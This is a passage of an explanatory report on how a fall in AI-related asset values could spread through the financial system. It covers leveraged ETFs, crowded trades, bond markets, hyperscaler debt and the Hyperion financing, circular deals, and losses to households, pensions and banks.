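| Double inverse | −2 | 6 | sells $30 |

Inverse funds add to the selling. An inverse fund with $100 starts with a $100 bet against the index. After a 5% fall, the fund is worth $105 but its bet has shrunk to $95, so it has to bet another $10 against the index. Inverse funds therefore push the price in the same direction as funds that bet on a rise at the end of the trading day.

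In July 2026 the Bank of England put US leveraged share ETFs at around $200 billion, compared with around $15 trillion for share ETFs without leverage. If the $200 billion is investors' money, split equally between double and triple funds, and every index and share they follow falls by 5% in a day, the funds have to sell 4 × 5% × $200 billion = $40 billion. The 4 is the average of L(L − 1) for leverage multiples (L) of 2 and 3. The funds would have to sell $20 billion if all were double funds and $60 billion if all were triple funds.

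If about $1 trillion of US shares change hands on a normal day, sales of $40 billion are 4% of that, which the market could easily absorb over a whole day. But the funds do most of this trading near the close. If a tenth of the day's trading takes place in the closing auction, when exchanges set the final price, the sales would equal 40% of a normal auction. This comparison overstates the strain somewhat, because the funds and the banks behind them also use index futures, which trade heavily in their own market.

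The effect is stronger in single shares. Funds that multiply the return of one company's shares held about $41 billion, according to ETF Action's *Weekly Channel Summary*. If they all doubled the daily return, a 10% fall in the shares they track would make them sell about $8.3 billion of shares in fairly few companies. Single-share products account for roughly half the trading in all leveraged share funds, according to *Leveraged ETFs have stopped being a niche trade. The charts prove it*, an article by the data vendor Ultumus.

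These funds are also concentrated in a few themes. The ten leveraged ETFs that earned the most from lending out their shares in the first half of 2026 mostly track AI, semiconductors, electric vehicles, crypto-linked companies and volatile regional technology shares, according to S&P Global (2026). A fund that doubles Tesla's daily return came first, with more than $1.16 billion on loan. Traders usually borrow shares to bet against them, so this ranking shows which funds investors disagree about most and may not match a ranking by size. The Bank of England also found that funds holding AI-related shares had grown particularly fast, mostly with retail investors' money.

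The Bank compared the present build-up with the period before the sell-off of summer 2024, when amplification made price swings much larger. But unlike hedge funds, investors in leveraged ETFs can lose only what they paid in and face no margin calls. Other traders can also easily work out the size and direction of the funds' rebalancing trades before the close. Some may sell ahead of those trades, but others will offer to buy at a slightly lower price.

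New money can also offset the selling, because a triple fund buys $3 of exposure for every $1 investors put in. To cancel the whole rebalancing trade, inflows must equal (L − 1) × the fall × the fund's assets. For a triple fund after a 5% fall, that is a tenth of its assets in one day.

Retail investors sometimes buy after falls. The combined assets of three heavily traded leveraged funds, two that follow the Nasdaq 100 and one that follows chip shares, fell from $54.8 billion in January 2026 to $39.5 billion in March, and then more than doubled, according to Ultumus. Part of the rebound came from rising prices, multiplied two or three times by leverage, and part from new money. But inflows of the size needed on a bad day look unlikely. After a 5% fall, those three funds alone would have needed inflows of $2 billion to $4 billion in a day, while the whole category of leveraged and inverse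 share funds took in $2.49 billion in an unusually good week described by ETF Action. Inflows can also add to momentum, as they did in another week when a triple-leveraged chip fund drew $585 million while chip shares were rising.

Funds that keep a fixed mix of shares and bonds buy shares after a fall, as the first row of the table shows. A fund with a 60% target for shares, for instance, buys enough to get back to 60%. It would take about $3.3 trillion in such funds to buy the $40 billion of shares in the example. Pension and retirement funds hold trillions of dollars in mixes like this, so they could buy that much, but many of them adjust once a month or once a quarter, while the leveraged ETFs sell the same afternoon. The two groups' trades may largely cancel out over a few weeks, but the price swing in the meantime could still set off margin calls.

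### Crowded momentum positions

Momentum investors buy shares that have recently risen and sell or bet against those that have fallen. The strategy works well while a trend lasts, and it leads many funds to hold the same shares without coordinating. According to the Bank of England, hedge funds concentrated in semiconductors as AI share prices climbed. This pattern suggests that many were following the trend.

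In a crowded trade, one fund's sale lowers the value of every other fund's collateral. Even funds that seem protected against a market fall can lose money. Suppose a fund with $100 million has bought $200 million of chip shares and bet against $200 million of software shares, a popular combination if investors think AI will hurt software firms. If the whole market falls by 10%, the fund loses $20 million on chips and gains $20 million on software. But if similar funds all close their positions at once, they sell chips and buy back software, which pushes chip prices down and software prices up. If chips fall by 10% and software rises by 5%, the fund loses $30 million, or 30% of its own money, even if the market as a whole has barely moved.

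Something similar happened in August 2007, when many funds that traded shares by similar statistical rules lost heavily within a few days, though the wider US market hardly moved that week. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo thought the most likely cause was one large fund closing its positions quickly.

Crowding also raises margins through correlation, the degree to which prices move together. Brokers usually ask for less margin on a varied portfolio. Suppose a fund splits its money equally between chipmakers and power companies, and the two halves are equally volatile. If the correlation between them rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the portfolio's volatility rises by about a quarter, even if each half is no more volatile than before. A broker that sets margin by volatility would then ask for about a quarter more. The Bank of England has warned financial firms that technology and utility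 shares may now move together more closely in a crisis than the firms assume in their models, because both depend on the building of data centres.

Some funds follow rules that make them sell after volatility rises, whatever the price. A fund that aims for a constant level of risk halves its holdings when market volatility doubles. These funds usually buy again when volatility falls, but their selling makes the first days of a sell-off worse.

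The evidence for crowding in AI shares is weaker than the evidence on prime brokerage, since it rests mostly on what traders have told the Bank of England. A concentrated position is also not necessarily leveraged. A fund that bought chip shares with its clients' money can hold them through a bad month, though its clients may withdraw. In May 2026 the ECB warned that unexpected withdrawals and margin calls could strain non-banks in a volatile market, especially corporate bond funds, which hold little cash.

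### From shares to government bonds

Large hedge funds often trade both shares and government bonds. A fund that needs cash for a margin call tends to sell whatever it can sell fastest and at the smallest loss, usually government bonds.

The amounts can be large because funds borrow much more against bonds than against shares. In the cash-futures basis trade, a fund buys a government bond and sells a futures contract, a promise to deliver such a bond later at a fixed price. The fund earns the gap between the two prices, which is tiny, so it borrows most of the purchase price through repo, a short-term loan against the bond. In November 2025 hedge funds' borrowing in the repo market for gilts (UK government bonds) was close to £100 billion, and a small number of funds accounted for more than 90% of it, according to Finadium's *BoE stability report highlights gilt repo, flags future leverage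 ratio changes*.

The fund that owed its broker $20 million might also run a bond trade with leverage of 20. To raise the money, it could sell $60 million of chip shares in a falling market, or take $20 million out of the bond trade, which would force it to sell $400 million of bonds. Government bond markets can absorb that from one fund, but they might struggle if many funds did it in the same week while repo lenders were also tightening their terms. According to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*, the Bank's December 2025 report described how forced selling could lead to more forced selling when funds cannot refinance their loans.

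A government bond pays fixed interest, so a lower price means a higher yield for the next buyer. Governments then pay more to borrow, and mortgage rates and company borrowing costs tend to rise too. Similar funds make similar trades in several countries, so losses in one bond market can lead them to sell in another. A fall in American chip shares could therefore make borrowing more expensive in Britain or Italy, even though few of the companies involved are listed there.

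The basis trade limits this effect a little. A fund that closes it sells the bond but also buys back the futures contract, so the two transactions partly offset each other and overall interest rates may not move much. But closing the trade can strain the link between bond and futures prices, and dealers must find buyers for the bonds. In March 2020, when funds closed such trades in US government bonds and many other investors were selling too, the Federal Reserve had to buy huge amounts of bonds to keep the market working.

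Hedge funds amplified moves in government bond yields twice in 2026. When war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices early in the year, funds that were cutting their borrowing added to the rise in UK yields, according to the Bank of England. In its November review, the Bank reported that such cuts had also contributed to a rise in French yields, which began with worries about public finances and politics. The gilt market coped with the volatility, and few effects spread from France to other countries. Hedge funds' net repo borrowing has fallen somewhat since July.

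Both episodes began with trouble in energy or government finance. They show that leveraged funds can amplify a move in bonds. The other part of the mechanism, heavy sales of bonds to cover losses on AI shares, has been warned about but not yet seen in a large episode.

The ECB raised the same concern in its November review, noting that leveraged investors, who react quickly to news, were a growing presence in European government bond markets. It warned that hedge funds could make swings in those markets larger, according to Hedgeweek's *ECB warns hedge funds could amplify European sovereign debt volatility*. ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić also called for stronger safeguards, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *ECB calls for hedge fund leverage limits and tougher margin safeguards*.

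Bad news about AI could affect government bonds without any forced selling. Investors currently expect AI to raise economic growth, which makes public debt easier to sustain. If a country's debt equals a year of its national income, growth half a percentage point lower than expected would, all else equal, raise its debt by an extra half a percent of national income each year, or about five points in a decade. The Bank of England warns that investors who stopped expecting AI to raise growth could demand higher yields from heavily indebted governments.

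When share prices crash, investors usually move money into government bonds, which lowers yields and makes borrowing cheaper just as the economy weakens. These purchases could easily outweigh the sales by hedge funds. This effect is less dependable when inflation is high, as in 2022, when shares and bonds fell together. In late 2026 energy prices were again pushing up inflation, and government bond yields in several advanced economies were close to their highest in almost two decades.

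## How does AI debt carry losses to lenders and bond investors?

AI companies themselves have borrowed heavily since 2025, so bad news about AI can now hurt lenders even if no hedge fund has to sell shares.

### Why profits stopped covering the cost

Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its business minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. If that spending rises by more than the cash earned, free cash flow shrinks and can turn negative. The company may still report record profits, because its accounts spread the cost of the equipment over several years. The five hyperscalers' combined free cash flow has been shrinking in this way, and in July 2026 the Bank of England reported that analysts expected it to keep shrinking.

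Building plans also grew much faster than forecast. In December 2025 analysts expected the five companies to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, but by July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion. Strong cash flow had limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow until this year, according to 樊's account of the Federal Reserve's November report.

In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money, or roughly $500 billion a year, coming from outside, mostly as debt. Lichtenberg reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) that by October 2026 borrowers had already issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The two figures may not cover the same borrowers, but debt is growing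 faster than the 2025 estimates implied.

Hyperscalers could stop borrowing by building less. That would protect their own lenders, but chipmakers, builders and data-centre developers depend on hyperscaler spending, and many of them have debts too.

### How much the AI companies owe

In November 2026 three central banks published totals for the large technology companies' obligations. The totals look alike but measure different things.

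| Central bank | Companies | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Debt plus off-balance-sheet commitments | just over $4 trillion |
| ECB | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Off-balance-sheet commitments only | more than $4 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | The ECB's list without Anthropic | Leases that have not started, take-or-pay contracts, residual value guarantees | more than $3 trillion |

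*European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) is the source for the ECB's list of companies. A take-or-pay contract obliges a buyer to pay for an agreed quantity even if it uses less. A residual value guarantee is a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset ends up worth less than an agreed amount. Under US accounting rules, a lease does not appear on the tenant's balance sheet until the tenant can use the building, so a company can owe years of rent on an unfinished data centre without reporting it as debt.

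These commitments are much larger than the debt on the balance sheets of the seven companies that the Federal Reserve examined, which exceeded $800 billion by mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). But adding the two figures would exaggerate the burden, because the Federal Reserve did not discount the commitments. At an interest rate of 5%, a promise to pay $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today. If the $3 trillion fell due evenly over 15 years, it would be worth about $2.1 trillion now at the same rate. The $3 trillion also includes guarantees at their maximum, and most guarantees cost nothing if things go well.

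The ECB's total can also include the same computing twice. If Anthropic commits to buying computing from Amazon, and Amazon leases a data centre to provide it, the total can include both commitments, even though Anthropic's payments would help cover Amazon's rent.

AI's share of the bond market depends on which bonds and borrowers are counted. According to the Bank of England, the five hyperscalers accounted for 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt at the end of 2025, but more than 15% of corporate issuance in the first months of 2026. They are expected to account for about 8% of this year's issuance worldwide. The Federal Reserve's figure is much higher, at about 31%, because it excludes banks, which borrow a lot, and includes all investment-grade borrowing tied to advanced computing.

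Even when hyperscalers issue a large share of new bonds, their share of all outstanding bonds rises slowly. Suppose a market has 100 bonds of equal size, 3 of them from hyperscalers. Over a year, 10 bonds from other companies mature and 20 new ones are issued, 3 of them by hyperscalers. Hyperscalers then account for 6 of 110 bonds, or about 5.5%. The Bank of England judged in July that the immediate risk was contained, mainly because the existing stock of hyperscaler bonds was small. But JP Morgan expects technology companies to overtake US banks by the end of 2026 as the largest group of borrowers in dollar investment-grade bonds.

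Most hyperscalers could absorb a bad year because they have low debt and credit ratings of AA− or higher, near the top of the scale. The weaker borrowers are in the high-yield market, where companies with lower ratings pay more to borrow because they are more likely to default. AI companies issued 41% of new US high-yield bonds in the first half of 2026, excluding bonds that replaced older ones. At the end of 2025, they made up 1% of JP Morgan's high-yield index. The OECD estimated that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

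### Hyperion, from tenant to bondholder

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the best-documented example of a data centre that a hyperscaler uses without borrowing the money itself. Meta (2025) put the cost of the buildings, power supply, cooling and network connections at about $27 billion. That does not include the chips. The financing works like this:

1. Meta put land and half-finished construction into a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, took 80% and paid in about $7 billion in cash. Meta kept 20% and received a one-off payment of about $3 billion.
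2. Beignet Investor LLC, a special purpose vehicle, sold $27.3 billion of bonds that pay 6.58% a year and mature in 2049. The asset managers PIMCO and BlackRock were among the buyers. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune (2025).
3. Meta agreed to rent the whole campus once it is finished. The lease runs for four years, and Meta can extend it. The rent pays the bondholders.
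4. Meta guaranteed the campus's residual value for the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves and the campus has lost too much value, Meta pays cash to the venture, up to a cap.

Leases on large data centres usually last at least ten years, according to Bisnow, so a four-year lease leaves lenders unusually exposed to the risk that the tenant won't renew. The guarantee makes up for that risk, and Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that it set off a bidding war among lenders. Meta also bears much of the construction risk. It owes rent even if the builders finish late and pays any costs above 105% of the budget, according to the investment blogger findvalue23, in *Study*.

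According to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that asked Louisiana's utility regulator to investigate the deal, if Meta left, Beignet would sell the campus and use the proceeds to repay the bonds before taking anything itself. The group says Meta would pay the difference if the sale did not cover the bonds and Blue Owl's investment plus a profit.

The cap makes the outcome less certain for lenders. In an example with invented amounts, Meta leaves after eight years, when Beignet still owes bondholders $20 billion, Blue Owl's funds are due another $3 billion under the guarantee, and Meta's payment is capped at $14 billion. The example assumes that bondholders are paid first and ignores Meta's own stake.

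| $ billion | Campus sells for | Meta pays | Bondholders receive | Blue Owl's funds receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing is scarce | 25 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Computing is plentiful | 10 | 13 | 20 | 3 |
| Data centres are nearly worthless | 4 | 14 | 18 | 0 |
| Data centres are nearly worthless and Meta cannot pay | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

During the guarantee's 16 years, bondholders lose money only if the campus loses most of its value or Meta gets into serious trouble. This is why S&P, the rating agency, could rate the debt A+, one step below Meta's own rating. S&P's analysts explained the decision in the webinar *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. The bonds' price rose about 10% soon after the sale, according to findvalue23, so investors seem to have thought them safer than their yield implied.

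But Meta would owe the most under the guarantee when it could least afford to pay. If Meta lost interest in AI while its rivals were still building, another company would probably pay a good price for the campus. If the whole industry had built too much, the campus would sell for little, and Meta would owe a large payment just as its AI business was disappointing and its other guarantees were coming due. The Hyperion bondholders would still get their money, but Meta's shareholders and other lenders would bear the cost.

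Meta's own bonds maturing in 2053 yielded 5.44%, according to findvalue23, about 1.1 percentage points less than Hyperion's. On $27.3 billion, that difference costs about $310 million a year. In return, Meta gets the right to leave and reports less debt. At a 5% interest rate, if Meta rented a building for $2 billion a year on a 20-year lease, it would report a debt of about $25 billion. With a four-year lease and an option to renew, it would report about $7 billion, unless the accountants considered renewal reasonably certain.

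Critics think this understates what Meta owes. The rating agency Moody's has warned that short leases and residual value guarantees can hide the scale of hyperscalers' obligations, according to the trade publication Capacity. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reported that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted that the Hyperion vehicle could stay off Meta's balance sheet but listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a label for the hardest judgements in an audit.

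Lichtenberg compares such arrangements with the vehicles that Citigroup, the US bank, kept off its balance sheet before the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of their assets back onto its books to prevent downgrades and forced sales. The comparison is fair on hidden obligations, but Citigroup's vehicles relied on short-term loans that they had to renew every few months, and they collapsed when lenders refused. Hyperion's bondholders cannot demand repayment before 2049, so a loss of confidence would lower the price of the bonds without forcing Beignet to sell the campus.

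Other data centres have weaker support. The tenant may be an AI developer that pays rent with its investors' money, and there may be no rich company backing the lease. If the tenant stops paying, the lenders must find another or sell a building that few companies can use. Investors also seem to have become more cautious. Meta's $12 billion vehicle for a data centre in El Paso, Texas, had to offer noticeably higher yields, according to Capacity.

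### Losses without a default

Bond investors can lose money even if the borrower never misses a payment. A 20-year bond that pays 6% a year is worth its face value when investors want a 6% return. If they start to worry about the borrower and want 7%, the price falls by about 11%. A five-year bond would lose about 4%, because investors would receive the below-market interest for only five years. Most AI debt so far runs for more than ten years, so its price moves a lot when investors change their minds about AI.

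An investor who holds the bond to maturity is repaid in full, but a fund whose clients are withdrawing may have to sell at the lower price. A borrower whose bonds have fallen also pays more interest when it next borrows, which matters to companies that need new funding every year.

A similar fall in value could happen without any single piece of bad news. The ECB describes a case in which AI earnings disappoint and the hidden commitments gradually turn into reported debt, as Lichtenberg explains. The hyperscalers' leverage would rise and their credit ratings would fall, even if they borrowed nothing more. Investors already demand a higher premium to hold hyperscaler bonds.

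### Long loans on short-lived equipment

Lenders can take a borrower's equipment if it stops paying, but this fully protects them only while the equipment is worth at least as much as the remaining loan. AI chips lose value quickly, and nobody knows exactly how quickly. Suppose a company buys chips for 100, borrows 80 of that, and repays 10 a year for eight years. If it defaults after four years, it still owes 40, and the lender loses money if the chips sell for less than that.

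| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips' value if it falls by 20% a year | Chips' value if it falls by 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 | 50 | 51 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 41 | 13 |
| 5 | 30 | 33 | 8 |

If the chips lose 20% of their value each year, the lender is always covered, but only barely. If they lose 40% a year and the company fails after three years, the lender gets back 22 of the 50 it is owed. A four-year loan would be much safer, since the company would owe only 20 by then. But the company would have to repay 20 a year instead of 10, before it knows whether customers will come.

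Chips therefore suit shorter loans than most bond investors want to make, according to the Bank of England. Lenders have so far mostly avoided this mismatch by financing buildings, as in the Hyperion deal, and leaving the hyperscalers to fund the chips. This approach may get harder, since JP Morgan estimates that AI chips will need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years.

Evidence on how long chips stay useful is mixed. Older chips are still in demand because new ones are scarce, which supports the slower rate of decline in the table. Rapid improvements in new chips support the faster rate, since customers will pay little for an hour on an old chip if a new one does several times the work with the same electricity. The shortage is also weak evidence of how well chips would hold their value in a crash, because a crash would probably end it. Chips would then lose value fastest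 just when borrowers were failing and lenders wanted to sell the chips.

A shorter life also reduces hyperscalers' reported profits. If a company expects chips that cost 100 to last three years instead of five, its yearly depreciation charge rises from 20 to 33. The cash coming in would not change, but lenders and rating agencies look at profits as well as cash.

Buildings last longer than chips, but Hyperion's bonds could still outlast the guarantee behind them. Meta has promised only four years of rent at first, the guarantee covers 16 years, and the bonds run until 2049. If the campus opened in 2029, the guarantee would end in 2045, and for the last four years bondholders would depend on Meta renewing its lease or on the value of a 16-year-old data centre. The amount they were still owed by then would depend on how quickly Beignet repaid the bonds.

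### Circular financing

Circular financing connects the fortunes of suppliers, customers and lenders. It often involves a chipmaker, a cloud company that rents out computing power, and an AI developer. Suppose that:

1. The chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in the AI developer.
2. The developer signs a contract to rent computing from the cloud company for five years at $10 billion a year. It pays the first year's rent with the chipmaker's money.
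3. The cloud company uses the contract to borrow $30 billion. It adds the $10 billion of rent and buys chips for $40 billion.

The chipmaker reports $40 billion of sales, and the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and another $40 billion under contract, but no AI user has paid for anything yet. Of the $40 billion the chipmaker received, $30 billion came from lenders and $10 billion was its own money coming back.

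If the developer then finds enough customers, it pays its rent, the cloud company repays the loan, and the deal has helped everyone build sooner. Suppose instead that the developer's customers pay only $2 billion a year and nobody will invest more.

| $ billion, after the first year | Developer succeeds | Developer earns $2 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rent the cloud company can expect over the next four years | 40 | 8 |
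| What the cloud company's chips would sell for | 30 | 12 |
| What the cloud company owes its lenders | 30 | 30 |
| Value of the chipmaker's stake in the developer | 10 or more | 1 |
| The cloud company's next chip order | 40 | 0 |

Even if the developer hands over every dollar it earns, the cloud company can raise only $20 billion to repay $30 billion, and it still has to pay for electricity, so the lenders lose at least $10 billion. The chipmaker loses an order worth $40 billion, as an ordinary supplier would, and also loses $9 billion on the shares it holds. Both losses lower its own share price.

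Chipmakers often go further and guarantee lenders that chips will keep a minimum value, according to 樊. Suppose the chipmaker in the example had guaranteed $25 billion. Since the chips sold for $12 billion, it would have to pay the lenders the remaining $13 billion. With the $8 billion of rent, the lenders would get all their money back. The chipmaker would bear the loss instead, and if it has made dozens of such guarantees, one bad year for AI could make them all come due at once.

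Circular deals can also raise reported profits before any money arrives. If a new investor values the developer at 50% more, the chipmaker can report a $5 billion gain on its stake. According to Lichtenberg, the ECB notes that Alphabet and Amazon record revaluations of their Anthropic stakes under "other income". Nvidia owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. If AI developers lost value, such gains would reverse, and the investors' profits would fall even if their own customers kept paying.

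The IMF reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023 and found about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, IMF blog). Debt therefore provides about two-thirds of the finance. Companies usually pay out such sums in stages as data centres are built, so some of the money may still be unpaid.

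Customers have promised to pay the $1.4 trillion, but many of them will need new investors or many more users to do so. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that if one of the companies receiving investment got into trouble, its partners' revenue forecasts, the value of their investments and the quality of the debt in the deals would all fall.

Suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers and plane makers help airlines pay for planes, usually without harm. But a carmaker has many thousands of borrowers with different sources of income, while the big AI deals involve a few companies that all depend on demand for AI. In April 2026 the IMF wrote that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October it listed an AI-driven market correction among the three main risks to financial markets and cited circular deals as one reason.

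### Does AI borrowing make credit more expensive for others?

AI borrowing could raise other companies' borrowing costs even if AI companies repay everything. Investors have a limited amount of money to lend, and many cap how much they hold of any one company or industry, so a hyperscaler that wants to sell a lot of bonds may have to offer a higher yield. Investors then have less reason to buy other companies' bonds unless those yields rise too, an effect economists call crowding out.

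There was little sign of strain in the bond market by mid-2026. The Bank of England said that hyperscalers had issued about as much investment-grade debt that year as the British government, and that the market had absorbed it easily. Other companies could still borrow on good terms, and the extra yield investors wanted on US investment-grade bonds was low by historical standards.

The ECB reached a similar conclusion for Europe. Its president, Lagarde (2026), wrote to two members of the European Parliament in November that hyperscalers' bond sales had raised the companies' own borrowing costs in dollars and euros. The sales had only small, temporary effects on similar companies' bonds and no significant effect on government bond yields. Euro area investors had bought the new bonds while also adding to their government bond holdings. Lagarde also thought the hyperscalers might help European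 companies by attracting more investors to the euro bond market.

These findings cover an early stage of the borrowing, as Lagarde acknowledged. Later evidence is less reassuring about weaker borrowers. In November the Bank of England reported that lower-rated AI borrowers were paying a larger premium over safe bonds, according to EconoTimes. The Federal Reserve found little change in the premium on investment-grade bonds but a slight rise for high-yield companies.

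According to Morningstar, the Bank of England also thinks AI investment may be helping to push up real interest rates worldwide. Comparing how other borrowers fare when hyperscalers sell bonds would not reveal this, because a slow rise in interest rates affects everyone at once. The effect is also hard to separate from those of government borrowing and the energy shock. If the Bank is right, households and companies with no connection to AI are already paying a little more to borrow.

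## Who would bear the losses, and how badly would the economy be hurt?

Households would bear most of the losses in an AI share crash because they own most shares, directly or through funds and pensions. Banks would lose far less, but their losses could do more harm because banks that lose capital may lend less.

### Households

American households held about $51 trillion of shares and mutual funds in mid-2025, according to *What If?*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser. Shares make up 21% of their wealth, a proportion about a quarter higher than at the height of the dot-com boom. AI-linked assets produced nearly half of the gain in that wealth in one recent year, according to The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession*.

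Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former first deputy managing director of the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that a stock market fall as large as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion, or about 70% of US GDP in 2024 (essay for The Economist, reprinted in the Catalan newspaper Ara, 2025). Investors in other countries would lose more than $15 trillion, about 20% of the rest of the world's GDP. They lost about $2 trillion in the dot-com crash, or $4 trillion in today's money.

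The estimated loss depends on how one measures the dot-com crash. Econbrowser tested a 26% fall, which would cost American households about $13 trillion. Gopinath's figure implies a fall of about 40% on the same holdings. Her estimate is closer to the full decline in that crash, when the S&P 500 lost almost half its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

Much of the loss would cancel recent gains. If the S&P 500 fell 45% from its June 2026 level, it would return to roughly where it stood in spring 2023, so people who bought before then would still have what they paid. The losses would also be spread very unevenly across households, since the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

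European households have less at stake. If the €440 billion of US technology shares that euro area households hold through funds fell by 45%, they would lose about €200 billion, a little over 1% of the area's yearly output. This estimate leaves out shares they own directly or through pensions, but it is still far smaller than the American figure.

Changes in the dollar's value could make foreign investors' losses smaller or larger. The dollar has usually risen in a crisis, even one that began in the US, because investors wanted safe American assets. If a British saver's US shares fall by 45% and the dollar rises by 10% against the pound, the saver loses about 40% in pounds. If the dollar falls by 10%, the loss is about 50%. Gopinath doubts that the dollar would rise next time, because it fell in 2025 even though most economists expected US tariffs and government spending to strengthen it,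 and because foreign investors have begun to insure themselves against further falls.

Foreigners now hold about $41 trillion of US shares, according to *The Third Wave*, a speech by Gopinath (2026) at a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference. That equals 44% of the GDP of all other countries, up from about 20% before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2025 US liabilities to foreigners exceeded US assets abroad by 90% of US GDP. Borrowing explains only about 50 points of that gap, and the rest comes from the rise in US share prices, so a crash would make foreigners poorer and reduce US net liabilities.

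### Pension funds and insurers

In a defined contribution pension, the saver bears the whole loss when investments fall, because the pension depends on what they are worth. Young British savers often have most of their pension in shares. If 80% of a pension is in a fund that tracks the world's stock markets, and AI companies make up a quarter of those markets, a 40% fall in AI shares reduces the pension by 8%. If all US shares fall by 45%, the pension loses about 18%, even if every other market holds steady. Someone close to retirement with 20% in the same fund would lose about 4.5% from that fall in US shares.

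In a defined benefit pension, the employer promises a fixed income and has to cover any shortfall. American state and local governments run many such schemes and hold large share portfolios in them, so taxpayers or public services would eventually bear part of the losses from a crash. Private British schemes hold mostly bonds, so a fall in AI shares would barely affect them. They would be more exposed if trouble spread to gilts (British government bonds). In September 2022 a jump in gilt yields forced funds that invested borrowed money for these schemes to sell gilts quickly, and the Bank of England had to buy gilts to stop the spiral. The Bank says those funds have since become more resilient, which helped the gilt market cope with the 2026 energy shock.

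Life insurers are natural buyers of AI debt, because they owe payments decades ahead and most AI bonds run for more than ten years. An insurer that can wait for repayment doesn't need to sell when the price falls, but it has little capital, so even modest losses matter. If an insurer has assets of 100, owes policyholders 92 and holds 5 in data-centre bonds, a 20% loss on those bonds costs it 1, an eighth of its capital. A downgrade can also hurt, because regulators usually require more capital against lower-rated bonds. With unit-linked policies, common in Britain and the euro area, customers choose the investments and bear the losses themselves.

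Pension funds and insurers have moved more money into derivatives and assets that are hard to sell, and they increasingly rely on the same asset managers, according to Vamvakidis and Wu. This makes it more likely that they would have to sell or face margin calls at the same time. An insurer that holds a private loan to maturity is a steady lender, but it cannot quickly raise cash from that loan.

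### Investment funds and private credit

Ordinary investment funds pass losses straight to their investors. Investors who stay can also bear losses for those who leave early, especially when a fund holds loans that rarely trade. Suppose a fund with 100 units values its loans at 100 in total, but they would sell for only 90. If investors withdraw 20 units at the official price, the fund pays out 20 and keeps assets worth 70. That 70 is shared among the other 80 units, so the investors who stayed lose 12.5% instead of 10%. Investors who suspect that the loans are overvalued therefore have a reason to withdraw before others do.

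In the euro area, investment funds and insurers are among the main buyers of corporate bonds, and hyperscalers now sell bonds in euros. The ECB considers this debt a direct exposure to AI valuations, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). The ECB sees greater weaknesses in some types of non-banks than in banks.

Investors in private credit funds usually take losses before the funds' lenders do. Those investors include pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals. In May 2026 the ECB warned that greater exposure to private credit firms in North America could endanger Europe's financial system, according to Ara (2026).

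A private credit fund's borrowers can also suffer. Many direct-lending funds have promised to lend more whenever a borrower asks. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that if credit tightened, companies would ask for that money just when the funds were short of cash. Some of the companies that needed credit most would not get it, and most of those companies might have no connection with AI.

### What banks have lent directly

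The most detailed public study of American banks' AI lending is the Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Greg Cohen, Cooper Killen and Simon Lau. They used the loan-by-loan reports that banks with at least $100 billion of assets send to the Federal Reserve, mostly for the third quarter of 2025. The reports give each borrower's industry but not whether the borrower works on AI, so the researchers picked three industries closely linked to AI: software and computing services, electricity and gas supply, and semiconductors.

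Large banks had committed around $450 billion in credit to companies in these industries, and the companies had drawn around $150 billion of it. The banks' exposure could grow in a downturn because companies in trouble often use up their credit lines before they default. The committed amount equalled about 25% of the average bank's tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs losses first, and the drawn amount about 9%. Drawn loans were only 0.8% of the average bank's total assets.

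| Borrowers | Committed | Rated B or below | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $191 billion | $50 billion, or 26% | Overdue loans were under 0.5% of tier 1 capital at every bank |
| Energy and semiconductors | about $275 billion | $15 billion, or about 5% | Commitments exceeded 20% of tier 1 capital at about a third of banks |

A rating of B or below means a borrower has a material risk of default. Such borrowers account for 13% of large banks' business loan commitments and about twice that share of software loan commitments. Many weaker software companies are unprofitable and rely on investors' money to pay for AI. If investors stopped funding them, these companies would struggle to pay interest and would buy less computing, which would hurt chipmakers and power companies.

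A technical improvement could cause the same chain of losses. If AI models needed much less computing, demand for chips and electricity could drop and leave suppliers with unsold stock. Investors sold shares in makers of data-centre cooling systems in January 2026 after Nvidia announced that its new Rubin chips needed less cooling.

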